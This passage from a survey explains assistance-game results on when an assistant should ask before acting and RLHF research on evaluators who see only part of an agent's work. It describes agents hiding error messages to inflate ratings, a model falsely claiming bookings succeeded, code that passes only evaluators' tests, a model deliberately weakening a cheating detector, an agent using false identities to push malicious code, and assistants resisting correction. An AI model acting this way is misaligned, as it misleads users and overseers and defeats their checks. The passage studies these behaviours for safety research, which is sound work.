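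In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two types of code, with these payoffs for running the code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that she can see only whether the version starts with 1 or 2. She agrees if it starts with 2 and refuses if it starts with 1, because running the code is then worth −0.75 on average. The assistant does best to ask about both types, which earns the two of them an average of 1.

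If she can see the full number, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0. These answers are right for type B but wrong for type A on 1.0 and 1.1. Over the three versions, asking about type A now earns −2 + 3 = 1, while running it without asking earns 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The assistant therefore asks only about type B. Their average rises to 4/3, but she decides half as often as before.

Their other example is an assistant that fixes bugs. For a novice programmer, its help is worth 2, 3 or 4 when the code has few, some or many bugs. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. The programmer knows her own skill, and only the assistant sees the bugs. If the assistant can tell all three cases apart, it acts without asking when there are many bugs, since its help then benefits both kinds of programmer, and asks in the other two cases. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts without asking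 in both, because acting is worth a total of 8 over the four combinations of skill and bug level, while asking is worth 7. With less information, the assistant asks less often, and the average value of the interaction falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

When all players have the same payoff, more information never lowers the best average payoff they can achieve. Ehud Lehrer and colleagues proved a general version of this for single-step games in 2010. Among competitors, by contrast, a new piece of common knowledge can leave everyone worse off. The result also depends on how "more information" is defined. Suppose that a person and an assistant each see one of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and that acting earns 2 if the numbers differ and loses 1 if they match. The best plan averages 0.75. If the person instead sees only whether the numbers differ, and the assistant sees nothing, they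 can average 1. They have less information between them, but what she sees now depends on the assistant's number as well as her own. The theorem therefore allows information to be reduced only by noise that does not pass one player's information to the other.

More information improves the average payoff because it lets the pair act in a better set of cases. Depending on the payoffs, the assistant may have to ask more or less often to reach those cases. Garber and colleagues similarly claim that an assistant that can send more messages may ask less often. In their published example, always asking does equally well, but slightly increasing one payoff breaks the tie, and the claim then holds.

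### Wrong payoffs and costly questions

All these results assume the assistant maximises what she actually wants. Suppose a failed run on version 2.0 is in fact a loss of 4 for her, not 1, perhaps because she has a deadline. Running legacy code without asking then gives an average payoff of 1, so the assistant would do better to discard the code, which averages 5/4. An assistant that still put the loss at 1 would keep running the code and never ask the question that might correct its mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a 2018 result by Ryan Carey, who found that an assistant with a wrong prior about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in an assistance game. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise it may be a problem.

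One response is to make the assistant wait whatever the payoffs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives it five separate goals: to defer to the person, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. He weights them so that a lower goal can never outweigh a higher one. The assistant therefore always waits, whatever it or the person knows, which lowers the average payoff in the File Deletion Game without messages from 7/4 to 1.

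Messages could recover the loss, but Nayebi's truthfulness goal requires only that everything the assistant says is true, so a silent assistant satisfies it. Any reason to volunteer information must come from the task, which is the lowest-priority goal. Nayebi also proves that deferring to a person and benefiting her are logically independent. His guarantee that she will not be worse off on average needs further assumptions, including that she switches the assistant off whenever its action looks worse than stopping.

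So far, asking has carried no penalty. If each question in the File Deletion Game lowers the payoff by $c$, always asking averages $1 - c$, and asking only about modern code averages $7/4 - c/2$. The gap between the two plans grows with $c$, and above $c = 2.5$ the assistant does best by never asking. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the best strategy also depends on how much sending a message lowers the payoff.

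Garber and colleagues' game lasts one step, but over several steps an assistant may find other ways to learn what it needs. *The Veto Variable* notes that, in the original analysis of the off switch, an assistant that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and decide for itself. POAGs can have any number of steps, but Emmons and colleagues' examples have only one or two decisions.

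It is also uncertain whether a trained assistant would find an optimal policy. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that an assistant trained by a standard reinforcement learning method, with a recurrent network for memory, gave no help in a Minecraft environment, so the researchers turned to a planning method. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient ways for a person and an assistant to learn near-optimal policies over repeated rounds. Only the person has private information in that model, so it does not cover cases where an assistant hides things because of what it knows.

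### When she doesn't know the policy

An optimal pair works well together because each player knows how the other behaves. The assistant needs this knowledge to interpret the human's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the assistant should infer from one of her actions depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

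*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a person does not know what a request means. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, but the operator can't see this. Taking the item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, which makes taking the item worth 49 on average. The robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100.

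If she answers from her prior belief alone, she will let the robot continue. Asking would then reduce the reward by 100 and change nothing else, so the robot makes a grasp it knows is dangerous. If she understood that it asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it. Even though the robot is only 50% sure that she has these values, a policy of asking about faults would then gain $0.3 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$ on average. Over repeated rounds, she can learn to take requests seriously, either from what happens on the shelves or from the requests themselves, but a request affects her willingness to intervene only from the next round.

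Some results don't depend on her knowing the policy. Garber and colleagues also studied a person who ignores what being asked might imply. In the File Deletion Game she gives the same answers as before, so the assistant still does best to run legacy code without asking. But giving her more information can now lower the average payoff. Another of their games has three equally likely situations. Running the code earns 1 in the first whatever its type, earns 2 for type A but loses 3 for type B in the second, and always loses 4 in the third. If she can identify the situation, she agrees only in the first, and the average is 1/3. If she can tell only whether it is the third, she agrees in the other two. The assistant then asks about type A and discards type B, for an average of 1/2. An assistant that could choose what to show this person would therefore keep her from telling the first two situations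 apart.

### Telling helpful filtering from harmful hiding

The defence of the assistant that hid incompatible software was that its policy as a whole informed the user. One could reply that she sees only the shortened list, and can't tell from it whether the assistant removed software that wouldn't work or software it didn't want her to buy.

Emmons and colleagues allow for this in part. If she has a well-calibrated prior over the policies that the assistant might follow, she can still form calibrated beliefs. Suppose that two versions are available and exactly one is compatible, with equal chances for each. She is 90% sure that the assistant hides the incompatible one. Otherwise it always shows only version 2, because somebody paid for that. If she sees only version 2, the probability that it will work is

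$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.91$$

She can therefore use the list without knowing the policy, and she can learn about the policy from experience. If version 2 fails, she knows that the assistant was not helping. If she ever sees version 1 alone, she knows that nobody bought version 2 a place on the list. She learns much less if version 2 works once, because the chance that the assistant is helpful is then exactly 90% again.

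This way of learning fails when the harm does not show in the results. Suppose that two versions would both work and the assistant hides the cheaper one. Her installation succeeds every time, so she never learns from it that a cheaper version existed. The reply is therefore strongest where she can judge only the options she was shown. It does not refute the theorems, which concern optimal pairs and assume a shared reward, but it makes them less reassuring to someone who cannot check that assumption.

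Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. In the software example, the assistant could grey out the incompatible versions and explain why, but leave them on the list. The user would have the benefit of the filter without losing any information, and could test the filter by trying a version marked as incompatible. This requires an interface that can display the extra information and a user with time to check some of it.

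## Rewards given by observers who see only part

The players in an assistance game share a reward that depends on what the person really wants. Developers of language models have no such reward to train on, so they use people's judgements of the model's work. A model can get a good judgement by working well, but if the evaluator sees only part of the work, the model can also get one by changing what the evaluator believes about the rest, even if the work doesn't improve.

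### What feedback measures

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well with the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what this procedure optimises when the evaluator sees less than the agent.

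Call the sequence of states that the agent passes through a run, $\tau$, and its true return $G(\tau)$. The evaluator sees only $O(\tau)$, such as a log file. She has a belief $B$ about which run produced the log, and she judges the log by the return she expects:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

Lang and colleagues assume that she chooses between two logs by Boltzmann's rule, applied to these expected returns. With enough comparisons, her choices reveal the difference in $G_{\text{obs}}$ between any two runs. A learning system built on the assumption that she saw everything will use $G_{\text{obs}}$ as if it were the true return $G$. The policy it trains then maximises the observed objective $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's runs, instead of the true objective $J$, the average of $G$.

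### A hidden error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, either with ordinary logging or with a command that suppresses error messages. If the CUDA installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way. If it fails with errors suppressed, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the driver.

The driver alone is worth 1, and both programs together are worth 11. A visible failure to install CUDA brings the total to −4. Hiding the failure lowers it to −5 because the evaluator dislikes concealment. In the middle columns of the table, the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks a short log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a decision to stop. She therefore values the short log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. In the last two columns, the installation works only 10% of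 the time, and she is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

| Plan | True average | Average she sees | True average, harder task | Average a suspicious evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, hiding errors is worse than logging them but looks better to the observer, because a failure that would score −4 if logged scores only −2 when hidden. The incentive disappears if she thinks a short log hides a failure with probability above 5/6. On the harder task, however, her suspicion causes a different problem. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but she rates it higher if it attempts a further installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows that it is hiding nothing.

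An evaluator who knew the agent's policy would not be misled. If she knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and hid its errors, she would value every short log at −5, and her average valuation would equal the true average of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that the two objectives coincide whenever the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly. The optimal pairs in assistance games rely on similar knowledge. Evaluators rarely have such knowledge during training, when the policy keeps changing.

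### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far each run misleads the evaluator, separating runs that look too good from runs that look too bad:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\, G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error. A bar over either one denotes its average over a policy's runs. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

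- deceptive inflation if $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher
- overjustification if $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are both lower.

Hiding errors in the first case raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. Attempting the hopeless installation in the second case lowers the average underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but reduces the true return by 3.5, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

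Their main theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, if a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is optimal for the observed objective but not for the true one, and a policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for the true objective but not for the observed one, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof needs only subtraction. For every run, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so for every policy the averages satisfy

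$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Compared with $\pi^*$, the policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the right-hand side is larger for it. Therefore

$$\left[\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\right] > 0$$

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, the evaluator overestimates $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ by more and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher, so the policy shows deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, she underestimates $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ by less and $J$ is lower, so the policy shows overjustification.

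The terms "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification" cover more behaviour than their names suggest. In another example, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library whose installer logs only errors. An empty log could mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried. If the evaluator is 90% sure that an empty log means success, the agent earns the most reward by stopping after Python, since trying to install NumPy might produce a visible error. This is deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, even though the agent has done nothing to justify itself. The evaluator would have slightly underestimated an honest agent's unlogged successes, and this agent avoids that underestimation by having no such successes. Neither definition requires intent, unlike the definition of deception used earlier for the signalling game.

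A wiser evaluator cannot always prevent the problem. Suppose a careful installation gives the best result but occasionally aborts, while a careless one always leaves the same log as a careful one that worked. If the evaluator prefers this log to the log of an aborted installation, the careless method scores best because it never aborts. If she prefers the log of an aborted installation, the agent scores best by aborting at once. Either way, training does not favour the careful method. Lang and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that the problem does not depend on Boltzmann's rule.

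### What a model of the evaluator can recover

Part of the problem is that the learning system treats the evaluator's ratings as if she had seen everything. Given her belief $B$, it could treat her rating of a silent log as an average over the runs she thought could have produced it. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four, while a system given $B$ learned the right one in three.

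In the NumPy task, knowing $B$ is enough to recover the true returns, because each return is a sum of rewards for separate steps and the evaluator's judgements of other logs determine those rewards. In the CUDA task, however, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her feedback reveals only the average return of the two cases. If she thinks they are equally likely, true returns of 11 for both lead to the same choices as returns of 1 with ordinary logging and 21 with errors suppressed. A system that learned the second pair would suppress errors even with a perfect model of her belief, and further comparisons of the same kind would never correct it.

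More generally, let $G'$ be any change to the returns that could come from changing the rewards of individual steps. If $G'$ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible log, the evaluator gives the same feedback for $G$ and $G + G'$. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. Both CUDA versions of the test had ambiguity, and they attribute the one success there to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

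Specifying $B$ is difficult because nobody has a belief about the entire state of a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler remedy for cases in which the evaluator sees less of the run than the reward model but understands what she sees equally well. The reward model is trained only on what she saw. In ordinary RLHF, it may be trained on the hidden failure together with her good rating, and so learn that hidden failures deserve good ratings. The proposed method prevents it from learning this from her ratings, but its judgement of anything she could not see depends on how well it generalises.

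### Evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's outputs. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and people judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

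The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and one that had learned from users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

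| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it answered correctly. Evaluators also tried no less hard, since they used their full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

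The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

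When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the effect, not reinforcement learning itself. The link to partial observation is weaker because evaluators had the whole passage or program in front of them, although the time limit restricted what they could check. They could also read a false argument in full and still believe it, which is a failure of reasoning rather than observation.

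### Users who cannot see the booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, over several rounds on feedback from simulated users. The model helped these users book flights and other tickets, but its booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the tool, and they tended to give poor feedback if the model mentioned the error.

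The model learned to say that the booking had gone through when it had not. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from learning to avoid bad feedback by lying about bookings. But because the filter did not change what the feedback rewarded, the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

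In another task, users asked a chatbot for advice about personal problems, and some of them gave good feedback when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change after this training. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The model inferred which users would reward harmful advice and exploited their vulnerability, rather than a limit on what they could see.

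All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The results show that training can find and exploit such feedback if it exists, but not how common it is among real users.

The booking example also depends on timing, because the user gives feedback before she finds out she has no ticket. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes limited observation from a failure to predict consequences. A user might see everything the assistant does and still rate its advice highly because she does not foresee how it will turn out. Showing her the tool's error message would expose the false booking but would not help her foresee the results of bad advice.

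### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on Qwen3 and Gemma3 developed several kinds of deception when the reward depended mainly on final outcomes. These models are newer, but the largest has only 8 billion parameters. Deception decreased when the researchers also trained a monitor to read the whole run and penalised the agent for any deception that a separate verifier confirmed.

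Li and colleagues also restate Lang and colleagues' result as an explicit trade-off. A worse policy can look optimal only if the extra error in its evaluation is at least as large as the true return it loses. In the first CUDA case, hiding errors lowers true return by 0.5 but adds 1.5 of evaluation error, for an apparent gain of 1. To remove the incentive to hide errors, an overseer has to reduce the extra error below 0.5 or impose a penalty greater than 1.

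Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on a larger, production language model. When asked to build a detector for models that cheat on their rewards, the model wrote a plausible one that it had deliberately designed to miss subtle cheating. This suggests that the problem extends beyond small models, but one case does not show how often it happens.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, propose a different explanation for persistent deception, in which the agent's model of the world is wrong and deceiving people is a rational response to that model. The agent may then keep deceiving people even when doing so carries real risks. They report that behavioural experiments on six families of recent models support the theory. If so, giving evaluators a fuller view may not be enough to stop the deception, because the mistaken belief is the agent's. The two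 explanations are compatible, since an agent can have a mistaken model of the world and also be trained by people who see only part of what it does.

### Games that reward false beliefs

In the experiments described so far, no reward depended on anyone's beliefs. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) adds a reward that does. In the game, four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find and shoot him, while one green soldier harvests wood. Blue and green soldiers see five squares in each direction, and red sees six. Nobody knows anyone else's team, so the red soldier benefits from passing as a helper.

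The researchers gave the red soldier a bonus for actions that would make an observer less likely to think it was red:

$$\text{bonus} = -\log \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a \mid h)}{\sum_z P(z)\, \pi_z(a \mid h)}$$

Here $\pi_z(a \mid h)$ is the probability that a soldier on team $z$ takes action $a$ after history $h$, and $P(z)$ is the observer's prior probability for team $z$. A Bayesian observer would multiply the probability that the soldier is red by the fraction.

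In an invented example, a blue soldier sees five others, of whom one is red, one is green and three are blue, so it starts by giving each a 20% chance of being red. If one of them shoots in a direction that a red soldier would choose with probability 0.5 and anyone else with probability 0.02, the chance that the shooter is red is multiplied by 4.3, to 86%, and the bonus is about −1.5. If that soldier instead walks beside the general, which a blue soldier would do with probability 0.5 and a red or green one with probability 0.1, the chance that it is red falls to 6% and the bonus is about 1.2.

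The history $h$ in the formula is what the red soldier thinks the observer believes the soldier has seen, which may differ from what the soldier has actually seen. Shooting towards the general gives the red soldier away only if the observer believes the soldier knew the general was there. Calculating the bonus therefore requires a nested belief, so Aitchison and colleagues trained a separate part of the network to predict how other agents would interpret the soldier's actions. This part learned by comparing its predictions with the other agents' own predictions. The researchers discarded it after training, when the soldier no longer needed to calculate the bonus.

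They trained two groups of four agents, each agent from a different random seed. One group received only the game's rewards. In the other, red soldiers also received the bonus, weighted at one half so that it supplied roughly a quarter of their reward and did not distract them from winning. The researchers compared the groups' behaviour and pitted them against each other. They report that the bonus helped agents deceive others and also improved the deceiving agents' performance. The second result is a useful independent check because the game's outcome, unlike the bonus, does not depend on the red soldier's own estimate of what others believe.

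### Rewarded and unrewarded false beliefs

A red soldier without the bonus still has a reason to hide its team, because hiding can help it win. The kitchen robot has no such reason to create a false belief about the bowls.

| Agent | What its reward depends on | When a false belief raises the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot with its original reward | Its own actions | Never |
| Model trained on ratings | An observer's judgement | When it improves the judgement |
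| Red soldier without the bonus | The outcome of the game | When it helps red to win |
| Red soldier with the bonus | The outcome and others' estimated beliefs | When it helps red to win or hides red's team |

Only the last agent's objective specifies false beliefs, so the false beliefs caused by the other three all count as side effects under the 2023 description of epistemic side effects. An incentive like that of the red soldier without the bonus can also arise outside games. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes an agent that used false identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The agent was trying to solve a cybersecurity test and had not been instructed to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

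These incentives affect which remedies work. A penalty larger than what the kitchen robot gains by saving steps is enough to change its behaviour. A model trained on ratings is rewarded for the false belief itself, so if a developer blocks one way of creating that belief, training may produce another, as it did with the booking assistant. Klassen and colleagues included the person's later success in the kitchen robot's reward. Doing the same for a model trained on ratings would remove this incentive only if someone could measure that success without relying on the information the model selects.
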